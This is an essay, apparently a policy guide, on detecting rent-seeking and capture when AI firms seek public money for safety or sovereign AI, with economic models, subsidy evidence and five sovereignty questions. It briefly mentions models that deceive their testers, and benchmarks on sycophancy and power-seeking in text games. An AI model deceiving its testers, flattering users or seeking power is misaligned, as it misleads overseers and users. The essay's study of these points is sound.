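# Detecting Rent-Seeking in Requests for Public Funding of Safe and Sovereign AI

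## What rent-seeking is, and why sincerity does not rule it out

Rent-seeking is spending effort and money to obtain a gain through government favor instead of by creating something of value. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s while studying monopolies, tariffs and import licenses. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because firms that build AI systems, or the data centers that run them, ask governments for public money on grounds of safety and sovereignty. The safety argument is that the money would pay for work that makes harm from AI less likely or less severe, such as testing, monitoring and security. The sovereignty argument is that the money would give the state AI that it can keep using on its own terms, whatever a foreign supplier decides, though people dispute how much control that takes.

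An official who receives such a request can check the budget, ask engineers whether the plan would work and look up what the applicant has built before, but cannot see why the firm wants the money. A company whose founders worry about AI risk can submit the same application, at the same price, as one whose sales staff have noticed that ministries respond to the word "safe". Even an official who could tell sincere applicants from cynical ones could still miss rent-seeking, because people can seek rents in good faith.

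### Rent and rent-seeking

The textbook definition of economic rent, which appears in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, is the amount producers receive minus the least they would have accepted to do the work. Suppose a firm would accept no less than $60 million a year to run a laboratory for testing AI models, which covers its costs and an ordinary return to its investors. If a ministry pays $100 million, the rent is $40 million. If the firm had already decided to run the laboratory at its own expense, the whole $100 million is rent, since the ministry could have had the work for nothing. The laboratory would then have no additionality, which is economists' term for the part of an activity that would not have happened without the public money.

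What firms spend to get the gain also matters, though economists overlooked it for a long time. In the standard account of the 1950s, a monopoly or a tariff moved money from consumers to a protected firm, and this transfer did not count as a loss to society. The only loss came from the purchases that higher prices discouraged, which one well-known study put at 0.07 percent of American national product. The economist Gordon Tullock (1967) argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* that this account left out the cost of obtaining the monopoly or tariff.

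Tullock (2003) later restated the point with an example in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*. A firm would earn $100 in monopoly profit if its rivals left the industry, so it spends $99 to force them out. Its accountants record a profit of $1, so a statistician finds hardly any gain from monopoly, although the firm spent $99 to secure it. Theft also uses up resources: the stolen goods only change hands, but the thief spends time stealing them and the victim buys locks.

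Krueger (1974) named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, seven years after the idea appeared. Krueger studied import licenses in India and Turkey, which were valuable because the governments issued so few. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India were worth 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, most of it from import licenses, and that import licenses alone in Turkey were worth about 15 percent of national product in 1968. Krueger described these estimates as rough.

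Knowing how firms competed is more useful to an official than knowing the totals. Where the Indian government gave out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines still had reason to build more, because extra capacity brought a larger share of a fixed number of licenses. Where officials chose the winners at their discretion, firms spent money on trips to the capital, offices there, bribes, and jobs for retired officials. A government that allocated AI money by the number of chips each applicant owned would repeat the capacity rule, and could expect some firms to buy chips to qualify.

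Krueger also observed that "people do not perceive themselves to be rent seekers". Few firms specialize in rent-seeking. It is usually one part of an ordinary business, alongside production and distribution, and Indian manufacturers who added workshops to win licenses could well have seen themselves only as industrialists. The definition does not depend on what the person believes. An AI company can fully believe in its public mission and still have ten staff working to obtain money for things it would have done anyway.

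### What the competition uses up

Tullock later built a simple model of how much firms will spend. Several firms compete for one prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if every dollar bought a lottery ticket. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out the mathematics. If the prize is worth V and there are n equal firms, each firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, and that happens when each spends

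V × (n − 1) / n²

For a prize of 100 and two firms, that comes to 25 each. Neither firm gains by changing its spending alone. If one raises its spending to 30 while the other stays at 25, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent, but its expected gain after costs falls from 25 to about 24.5. Spending 20 also leaves it slightly worse off. With ten firms, each spends 9, so together they use up 90 of the 100, compared with 50 for two firms, and each can expect to come out ahead by only 1.

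Under this model, if an AI fund offers one large award in a call open to anyone, applicants may together spend most of the award's value on lobbyists, consultants and presentations before any work begins. Some spending on applications is useful, since an applicant who builds a prototype keeps it even after losing. Only effort whose sole purpose is to influence the decision counts as waste.

A related model, in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026), applies more directly to safety claims. In it, candidates in a contest spend money to show what type they are, as a firm does when it tries to look responsible. With one winner and some simplifying assumptions, the share of the prize that candidates waste is again (n − 1)/n. That share falls as the number of prizes rises, which is a modest argument for several smaller awards over one national champion.

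Tullock was the first to notice that actual rent-seeking, at least in the United States, looks much smaller than the models predict. Hillman and Ursprung support two of his explanations. One is that when every member of a group would benefit from the prize, each leaves the lobbying to the others. If two consortia of 20 firms each compete for a shared computing facility, and winning is worth $10 million to every member, the two consortia together spend only $5 million in the model, although the winning firms gain $200 million between them. The figures of 50 and 90 therefore fit a contest among single firms for a private award far better than a sector's joint request for something everyone can use.

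The other explanation is political accountability. Voters dislike open handouts, so the rents that survive tend to be indirect. In Tullock's example, a city that wants to favor bus drivers runs more routes than passengers need instead of simply raising drivers' pay. This creates jobs for drivers but costs taxpayers more than a raise would, because they also pay for the extra fuel and buses. A ministry under pressure to help a domestic computing company could similarly commission a national model that no department will use. The public would then pay for the chips and electricity on top of the company's gain.

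### Money and rules

Firms can seek gains from the state's budget or from its rules. The economist George Stigler covered both in his 1971 essay *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Its opening lines, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), describe a state with the power "to prohibit or compel, to take or give money". Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture, in which rules, or the body that makes them, are steered toward the interest of the regulated firms. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in the essay.

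Subsidy capture is the equivalent problem in public funding, where recipients steer a program to serve them more than its stated purpose. The two can occur separately. When AI laboratories called in 2026 for limits on AI, for instance, they were asking for rules, which require a different test from a grant application. A rent from a subsidy comes out of taxes, appears in a budget and stops when the payments stop, whereas a rent from a rule comes from customers paying more and rivals staying out of the market, which no budget records.

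Useful rules can still produce such rents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Firms may also benefit from legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that AI developers who submit to safety certification by private bodies should in return be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Whatever the proposal's merits, this protection would be valuable to developers and would not be recorded as government spending.

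Stigler also connected the two kinds of gain. A cash subsidy open to all firms attracts new ones until little is left for each, so an industry that wants money will also want to limit who can receive it. A sovereign AI program that pays only national suppliers has such a limit built in. Independence from foreign suppliers may require this limit, but the limit also makes the subsidy worth more to the few firms that qualify. An official should expect those firms to argue for a narrow definition of "national", whatever their motives.

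Public money reaches AI firms in several forms, and the rent sits in a different place in each:

- A grant is money the firm does not repay. The rent is whatever exceeds the amount needed to get the work done.
- A tax credit lowers the firm's tax bill by a share of what it spends on some approved activity. Every firm that meets the definition collects it, including firms that would have spent the money regardless.
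- A loan guarantee is a promise that the state will repay a lender if the firm cannot. If it lets a firm borrow $1 billion at 5 percent instead of 9, it is worth $40 million a year to the firm, and the public may see no cost at all until the firm fails.
- An advance purchase of computing time commits the state to buy hours on a firm's machines before the firm has built them. The rent arises if the price is above what the firm would have accepted, or if nobody ends up needing the hours.
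- An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. Paying $100 million for shares worth $70 million is a gift of $30 million, though unlike a grant it gives taxpayers a share in any later success.

If the bus-driver argument is right, requests for less visible forms of support deserve closer scrutiny than requests for more visible ones. A guarantee can be worth more to a firm than a grant that attracts ten times as much debate.

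### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same policy. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the same laws because legal shops closed for the day. The two groups did not need to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a reason for the laws that they could repeat in public.

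The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors private over public governance of AI, applies the story to AI safety, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It argues that the advocates' concerns make it politically easier to support measures that burden smaller competitors, and that large firms can also use their expertise to secure "targeted subsidies or loan guarantees for themselves". The institute grants that many advocates are sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical, since people in an industry can share its critics' worries.

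This seems right so far, and it also applies to sovereignty, where officials worried about dependence on foreign technology are on the same side as domestic cloud companies. The institute's further claim, that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly for the favorable law, goes too far. Whether Sunday closing was good policy depends on its effects on drinking and smuggling, not on who supported it. The theory gives officials a reason to look hard at who gains from a request, but not to refuse every request from which someone gains, which would rule out nearly all public spending, including spending the theory's proponents like.

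A subsidy that strengthens a leading AI firm could increase both the risk of regulatory capture and the firm's attention to safety. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that a few firms were likely to dominate the most advanced AI systems and that this could contribute to regulatory capture. They also thought that a firm under less competitive pressure might take more account of safety risks.

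### Motive and effect

Motive and effect are separate questions, and they combine in four ways. The examples are invented.

| | The spending serves its stated purpose | The spending does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere applicant | A developer worried about misuse of its models asks for money to build a testing laboratory open to outside researchers, which it could not afford alone. | Founders convinced that their country needs its own model ask for money to train one. It does nothing that ministries could not already do by running a freely downloadable model on their own servers. |
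| Insincere applicant | A cloud company interested only in revenue builds a data center under a contract that lets the state take over its operation if a foreign buyer appears. | A company relabels its existing spam filtering as AI safety research and bills the state for it. |

Screening for sincerity would correctly classify the relabeled spam filter and the testing laboratory, but not the convinced founders or the cloud company. The founders would pass, probably easily, because conviction is persuasive and they have no guilty knowledge to hide. The cloud company would fail, and the state would lose a data center that did what the state wanted. People buy bread without asking whether the baker cares about hunger, and the state could buy a data center the same way.

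There are also practical reasons to prefer the test of effect. An official can write an effect into a contract and check it later, which is not possible with a motive. For example, the official can check that the laboratory opened, that outside researchers used it, or that the service kept running when engineers cut the foreign connection. The researcher who drafted a proposal, the finance director who priced it and the investors who approved it may also have different motives. And if professing concern won money, firms would spend more on professing it, which adds to the waste in the contest.

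Motive still has some value as a clue. Evidence that a firm was privately indifferent to the risk it describes in public is a reason to examine the claimed effect more closely.

The serious objection is that motive predicts conduct once the money is paid. No grant agreement covers everything. A firm that cares about safety will report an awkward test result even if the contract does not require it to, while a firm that does not care will do only what the contract requires. If so, an official who ignores motive ignores the best available predictor of behavior that nobody can monitor. This is a good argument, and it is strongest for work whose results are hard to measure, such as research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An official can check whether a computing cluster was built, but two years of disappointing research looks much the same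 whether the researchers tried hard or did not.

Predicting a firm's conduct from its motive seems to justify less than it first appears to, for two reasons. The forecast depends on reading motive correctly at the start, which the official cannot do. And the motive that counts is the one the firm will act on in year three, after a change of chief executive, a bad funding round or a takeover. Support itself can change what a firm wants. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* quotes a 2024 interview in which Krueger recalled that protected industries in India and Turkey were failing to thrive, asked for more protection and gave no thought to the world market. That is one observer's recollection, and it doesn't show what the owners intended when they began. It does fit the view that incentives after the award shape conduct at least as much as intentions before it. It is still reasonable to give motive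 more weight where the public can check less, but if the whole case rests on trust in the applicant, that is a sign that the grant needs to change.

### What it takes to prove capture

When a firm does well from public funding, critics will say that it captured the program. Stigler would have encouraged them, since followers of his essay took from it the method of inferring a policy's purpose from who gained. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues against this inference. It defines capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Evidence that regulation serves an industry well is therefore "deeply insufficient" to show capture.

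Their reasons apply to subsidies with little change. An industry may gain because officials made a mistake, because a program drifted, by coincidence, or as a by-product of a policy that serves the public. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that a match between what firms wanted and what government did may reflect ordinary representation or a real overlap of interests. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, observed that a search for winners will always find some, because every regulation redistributes income. Every program that pays firms also leaves some firm better off, and a fund for AI security would probably do so if any firm took part.

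Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a sound claim of capture. The person making it must

- state a model of the public interest that evidence and argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

In a sovereign AI fund, the first might be a written aim that ministries can keep a service running for a year without its foreign supplier. The second might be a change between the draft and final rules that dropped this requirement and added another that only one applicant could meet. For the third, an investigator would need something like the applicant's own submissions asking for that change, with signs that the applicant knew how it would affect the aim.

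Circumstantial documents are not enough to establish capture. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested man expected. A leaked email in which an AI executive looks forward to a new fund would be equally weak evidence.

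The standard is hard to meet, perhaps too hard. Carpenter and Moss think the American airline regulator of the 1970s comes closest, but they have doubts even about that case. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, they admit that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. They accept that they may miss some real capture, and think false diagnoses are currently the more common error. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new policy and agency, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced the benefits but some remain. This distinction is useful for funding because a program that gives recipients more than they needed can still be worth having. The sensible response may be to keep the program but pay recipients less.

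The definition also excludes sincere applicants, because it requires the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. The founders who wanted a redundant national model did not capture policy in this sense, though the public lost as much money as if they had. An investigator who accuses a firm of capture therefore has to prove intent, but an official deciding on an award can decline a request because the spending would not achieve its purpose, without accusing anyone.

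## When reducing AI risk justifies public money

Whatever the motive behind a request, officials have to judge whether the safety project deserves public money. The case for funding it holds only if four premises are all true. First, safety knowledge spills over to rivals and the public, so firms left to themselves do too little of the work that produces it. Second, officials can tell this work from other work. Third, public money leads to more of it. Fourth, no cheaper tool, such as a rule or a tax, would achieve the same result.

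### Why firms might do too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) was an early attempt to apply the idea to AI. A firm loses customers when its product harms them but loses much less when it harms other people, so it will spend less on protecting those people than the protection is worth to society. It may also spend too little on its customers' safety if they cannot find out how often the product fails and so cannot choose a safer one.

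Safety knowledge can be a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. For example, a company that pays to develop and publish a method for catching models that deceive their testers cannot charge the rivals that copy it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes this argument about training data that make models safer, which each developer has reason to leave for others to collect. The argument is weaker if customers will pay more for a safer product, because firms can then earn back part of the cost and will do part of the work without public money.

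A firm may do less to reduce AI risk than the public would want because it doesn't pay for the harm it does to bystanders, as it should, or because it can't sell the benefit that others get from a safety method it publishes. Paying the firm is a natural remedy for the second problem but an odd one for the first, and a grant application can easily fail to distinguish them.

The knowledge argument is strongest for exploratory research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a firm must pay large costs for such work before anyone knows the result, and much of the benefit goes to others, so the market probably supplies too little of it. It is unclear how much of the needed safety research is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements to existing products, which firms have a commercial reason to make.

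Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models in more detail where the shortfall would arise. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies bear the cost, not the supplier. The supplier can train the model to be safer, which helps every agency, and each agency can then train it further for its own purposes. Competition generally pushes the agencies to do more safety training than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The supplier may do less, because it must bargain over its fees and collects only part of the value it creates.

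The gap can be large. If the agencies pay by subscription and still do some training themselves, the supplier's effort as a share of the level that would be best for the industry is

φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

where φ is the supplier's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. With both at one half, the supplier does a quarter of what the industry as a whole would want. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The shortfall there is probably greater, since most victims of a catastrophe would be neither customers of the developer nor customers of its customers.

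The first premise therefore holds for some safety work, but only if the knowledge is shared. If a company keeps its test results and methods secret, rivals cannot copy them, so the work is not a public good and a grant for it cannot be justified as one.

### Whether officials can recognize safety work

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting ordinary improvements in an AI system's abilities as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, they scored 26 chat models on standard tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these scores they computed a single ability number for each model, and these numbers accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their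 ranking by ability. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the same order, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it was meant to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising AI systems abler than their overseers | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Grasp of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
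| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences in conversation | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure nearly the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. A company could therefore have trained a bigger model by its usual methods, reported gains on any of the first four benchmarks and called the result safety research. The last two rows are more encouraging for a funder. Bigger models did worse on sycophancy, so a grant to reduce it would at least have paid for an improvement that making models bigger did not bring.

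The choice of measure can determine whether a project appears to reduce risk. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1 percent correlation. An applicant that proposes its own measure of success therefore has considerable influence over how its work is judged.

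The models in this study date from 2024 or before, and the figures would probably differ for current ones, but the method still works. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability, and a ministry could ask applicants for the same number. It would not be conclusive, since a benchmark with a low correlation may not measure anything worth having, and work on a highly correlated one can still be useful. For example, a more accurate medical chatbot hurts fewer patients, but its developer can sell the accuracy and so needs no grant to pursue it.

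The label also has value outside grant programs. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use technical safety measures to influence the law. It draws on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that software can reduce the burden of law on a firm, either by helping it avoid existing rules or by changing future ones. One of the paper's examples of the second kind is evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to trigger their own voluntary precautions. They also describe the science as new and immature. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described it that way in a 2023 submission that urged governments to help develop it. In a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the same immaturity as a reason not to legislate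 "too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge describe the effect as a loop. Research money makes the evaluations look more credible, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments, while the continuing need for research becomes a reason to put off binding rules. They compare the outside testers that companies hire to the credit rating agencies that gave favorable ratings to the banks paying them. If they are right, a grant for evaluation science could benefit a firm both directly and by helping to delay regulation.

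Companies could hold both positions in good faith, however. A test may be sound enough for a firm to act on but too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety measures fail to protect anyone, or show that the measures delayed or weakened any law. Their evidence does show that firms have made the argument.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a related fear, that companies win by flooding regulators with technical information. They analyzed 2,664 written comments submitted to American federal agencies on 40 AI policy questions. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. This counts against capture through public comments alone, but the study did not test the influence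 of private meetings or research funding. A firm may also be able to sway regulators by framing the question well, without citing much evidence.

Officials can therefore identify only some safety work. Relabeling work to get public money is also an old practice. For example, Chinese firms reclassified ordinary expenses as research to qualify for a tax break.

### What the money adds

Suppose a firm would spend 70 on safety work without help. It receives a grant of 100 for safety work, and then spends 120. Only the difference between the two levels of spending is additional:

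additional work = 120 − 70 = 50

public cost of each additional unit = 100 / 50 = 2

money freed for other uses = 100 − 50 = 50

Before the grant, the firm spent 70 of its own money on safety work. Afterward it spends 20, because the grant covers the rest. It can spend the 50 it saves on anything, including more powerful models. Receipts would not expose this, since the firm can produce genuine invoices for 120 of safety work, more than the grant required.

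An award like this may still be worth making. If each additional unit of safety work is worth 3 to the public, the 50 additional units are worth 150, and the government has paid 100. But suppose half of the freed money, 25 units, goes into more powerful models, and each unit spent on those imposes harm worth 2 on other people. The total harm is then 50, which cancels the gain. The calculation depends on what the firm would have spent anyway and where the freed money goes, neither of which appears in the application.

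Paying only for spending above 70 would solve the problem if the official knew that figure. The firm knows it, at least roughly, and gains by understating it. If the official uses last year's accounts instead, a firm that expects a subsidy next year has reason to hold down its safety spending this year. European state aid law applies a similar test when it requires aid to have an "incentive effect" on what the recipient does.

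Economists measure additionality by comparing funded firms with similar firms that did not get the money. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied a program in northern Italy that invited firms to propose research projects, scored the proposals and funded those above a fixed threshold. Firms just above and just below the threshold are likely to be similar, so a difference in their later investment is probably due to the grant. The grants produced no significant increase in investment over the whole sample. Small firms did increase their investment, by about as much as they received, so an additional unit of investment, measured as in the example above, cost the public about 1. Larger firms did not increase theirs, so their grants seem to have produced no additional investment.

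British evidence on a different kind of aid is similar. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, examined investment subsidies for firms in poorer regions. The program deliberately chose places that were doing badly, so simply comparing them with unsubsidized places would mislead. The researchers therefore used changes in European eligibility rules, which altered the subsidy available in a place for reasons unrelated to how its firms were faring at the time. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without expanding. The firms that did expand became no more productive.

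*The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, an earlier version of the study by Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, reported no effect among firms with more than about 150 employees. It put the program's cost at only $6,300 per job, so the program was a good bargain despite the subsidies to large firms. According to What Works Growth, a British center that reviews evidence on local economic policy, firms had to pay 65 percent of a project's cost themselves and show in advance how it would create jobs. Neither requirement stopped large firms from collecting subsidies for projects they would have done anyway, because a big company with a real project already planned can easily meet both.

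*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* compares firms on either side of a new size limit, set by the British government, below which firms could claim more generous tax relief on research. The more generous relief substantially raised both research spending and patents. The estimated price elasticity of about 2.6 means that making research 10 percent cheaper would lead a firm to do about 26 percent more of it. A firm that would have spent 100 then spends 126, of which the government pays about 12.6, so each additional unit of research spending costs the public roughly half a unit. The paper suggests that the response was so strong because the firms affected were fairly small and short of finance.

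Evaluations of research and development subsidies have found gains in some programs and none in others, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular program. A firm's size and access to finance seem to be better guides. A small firm often has a worthwhile project that nobody will lend it money for, and a grant lets the project go ahead. A large firm has usually already funded the projects it considers worthwhile.

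Public money may still pay for safety work that a large AI developer would not otherwise do. The Italian and British studies measured investment, jobs and ordinary research, which companies undertake for profit. Some safety work, such as letting outside researchers look for embarrassing faults in its models, earns a developer nothing however much cash it has. The developer might spend almost nothing on such work unaided, in which case nearly all of a payment tied to it would be additional. The evidence supports a presumption against general safety grants to large firms, which an applicant could overcome by showing why it would not fund the particular work itself.

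The benefit of a subsidy can also be lost further along the supply chain. In Tsoy's model, the travel agencies cut back their own safety training when the supplier does more, and as long as they still do some, the reduction completely offsets the supplier's extra effort. If each agency wants 100 units of protection and the supplier provides 40, the agency adds 60. If a subsidy raises the supplier's contribution to 60, the agency adds only 40, so it saves money and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before. To make the chatbot safer, the government would have to subsidize the agencies or get the supplier to provide more than 100 units. The offset would not be this exact in a real supply chain, but an official who measures only the developer's spending could record a success when users were no safer.

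### Whether a cheaper tool exists

Governments normally regulate factories that pollute rivers, tax them or make them liable for the damage, rather than paying them to stop. They can take the same approach with AI. Besides the cost to taxpayers, a good economic reason not to pay firms to reduce harm is that doing so can increase the harmful activity.

Suppose a planned AI service would earn its owner 10 and cause harm of 30 to other people unless the owner spends 20 on safeguards. If the owner is liable for the harm, launching without safeguards loses 20 and launching with them loses 10, so the owner doesn't launch. Leaving aside any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, that is the right result, because making the service safe costs more than the service is worth. If the government pays for the safeguards, the owner launches and earns 10, and the public has spent 20 on a service worth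 10. If the safeguards fail to prevent some of the harm, say 5, the subsidy also adds harm that liability would have prevented. For a service that would earn 40, both policies lead to a safe launch, but under liability the owner pays for the safeguards.

This objection seems decisive against paying a developer to fix its own product, but it is much weaker against paying for knowledge. Liability gives a developer a reason to make its own models safer, but no reason to publish the method so that competitors can do the same. Regulators also cannot require a test that nobody has invented.

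Rules may also backfire. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company creates a general-purpose system and another adapts it to a specialized use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Standards on both companies, set at the right level, can improve both safety and performance. Tsoy's model, which has several competing downstream firms and different cost assumptions, does not produce the backfire, so the result may depend on the model's assumptions. Either way, a badly designed rule can be replaced with a better one, which still costs less than a subsidy.

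Tsoy compares audits and fines with subsidies. Audits and fines raise safety spending without a program budget, but they reduce the profit from using AI, which could slow its adoption or drive a supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the government has to fund them. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, which makes audits look more effective than they would be in practice. It also implies that a company will tend to prefer the subsidy whichever tool works better for the public, so its preference is little help to an official choosing between them.

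Even where safety knowledge needs collective funding, the industry can provide the money. Tsoy suggests covering part of a subsidy to the supplier by taxing the firms that benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compulsory insurance through a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together. Members would pay for each other's accidents, so requiring developers to join would come close to forcing them into a joint venture on safety research.

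*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the largest disasters and use some of the income to match developers' contributions to research projects. The matching formula, known as quadratic funding, favors projects with many backers. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives 100, the total is 100 and the public adds nothing. If four developers give 25 each, the square roots are 5 each and sum to 20, so the total is 400, of which the public adds 300. The formula therefore gives no public money to a project useful only to its sponsor and a lot to one that several competitors would pay for.

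The formula is vulnerable to rent-seeking, because a developer that splits its 100 among four friendly organizations collects the same 300. Somebody would have to check that the contributors were independent, so the proposal's expectation that projects would need little vetting looks optimistic. The basic idea is still good, because developers know which research they would use and reveal it when they pay for it.

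### Four common budget lines

Applications for AI safety money tend to combine several kinds of spending, and an official can test each separately.

| Budget line | Benefits spill over | Officials can identify it | Money increases it | No cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Yes, if testers publish | Mostly, though methods vary | Yes, if it goes to outside testers | Partly; rules can secure access and charge developers |
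| Security | Partly | Yes | Doubtful at large developers | Rarely; a security standard usually costs the public less |
| Alignment research | Yes, if exploratory and published | With difficulty | Likely at universities and small groups, doubtful at large developers | Largely; rules cannot order a discovery |
| General computing capacity | Little | The chips, but not their purpose | Doubtful at large developers | No |

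Independent testing has the strongest case for public money, provided the money does not go to the company being tested. Buyers and regulators cannot easily judge safety for themselves, so published results are useful to many people at once. A developer would run internal tests anyway, but it has less reason to pay for an outsider who might embarrass it. A rule could require developers to give testers access and cover their costs, with a public body choosing the testers so that developers do not pick their own, as bond issuers pick their rating agencies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and found no agreement on what such an exercise should cover, who should run it or what should happen afterward. It argued that using red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". A grant for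 "red-teaming" may therefore buy very little unless it names the system, the threats and the duty to report.

Security means protecting models and the systems around them from theft and tampering. It is easy to identify because engineers can inspect it. But developers already have a strong reason to protect their models, which are valuable assets, so a grant would mostly replace their own spending. They will not guard sufficiently against the harm a stolen model could do to the public, but a security standard can require them to add that protection at their own expense. Public money makes more sense for security tools that anyone can use and that no single firm would pay to develop.

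Alignment research fits the first premise best and the second worst. Training a model to follow instructions is part of making a product that people want to buy, so a large developer would probably do most of it without public money. The high correlation that Ren and colleagues found between MT-Bench scores and general capabilities also suggests that this training is hard to separate from general improvement. Public money is more likely to be needed for exploratory work on problems that do not yet affect sales, particularly at universities and small organizations that have no other source of funds. Some of that research will lead nowhere, but an official can at least require the recipients to publish it.

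General computing capacity has the weakest case as safety spending. A firm can use chips to train a safer model or a more powerful one, and it can rent them out, so most of the benefit is private. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models what happens when a government makes computing cheaper for developers who divide their effort between performance and safety. Safety can rise or fall, depending on which of the two improves faster with more computing. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer often helps if it cares much more about safety than its rival, but can often do harm if it cares only somewhat more. A very large subsidy may work where a smaller one does not. An official would have to guess how much each company cares about safety, and is unlikely to guess precisely enough. The paper also suggests research on contracts that exchange cheaper computing for a commitment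 to a given level of safety, which may be more practical.

Computing does pass when it supports one of the other lines, such as machine time for university researchers who study published models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects the great majority of academic and nonprofit users to use subsidized computing in socially useful ways, but it recommends oversight because poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for research that was too risky. An applicant that wants general capacity and cannot name such a use needs a different justification, such as national control.

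## When national control justifies public money

A firm that cannot justify general computing capacity as safety spending can still ask the state to pay for it on grounds of national control. Many governments are receptive to this argument. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023.

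The word "sovereign" gives an official little to check. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. That is sensible, but almost any domestic data center would fall somewhere on the spectrum. Five narrower questions have factual answers:

- Location: where do the machines stand?
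- Jurisdiction: which governments can order the operator to hand over data or stop the service?
- Operation: whose staff run the system and hold the administrator passwords?
- Ownership: who owns the chips, and who owns the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it?
- Continuity: what keeps running, and for how long, if a foreign supplier refuses service?

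A funding request can have a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. An American company could truthfully describe its data center outside Lyon as infrastructure in France, even if the data center uses American chips and serves a model whose weights never leave California.

The most persuasive argument for a subsidy is usually that it protects continuity, because ministers worry that a foreign government could switch off software that hospitals need. But funding construction guarantees only that the building will be in the country. If the contract pays out when the building opens, the state could pay in full for a service that would stop on the first day of a cutoff.

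### When a supplier refuses

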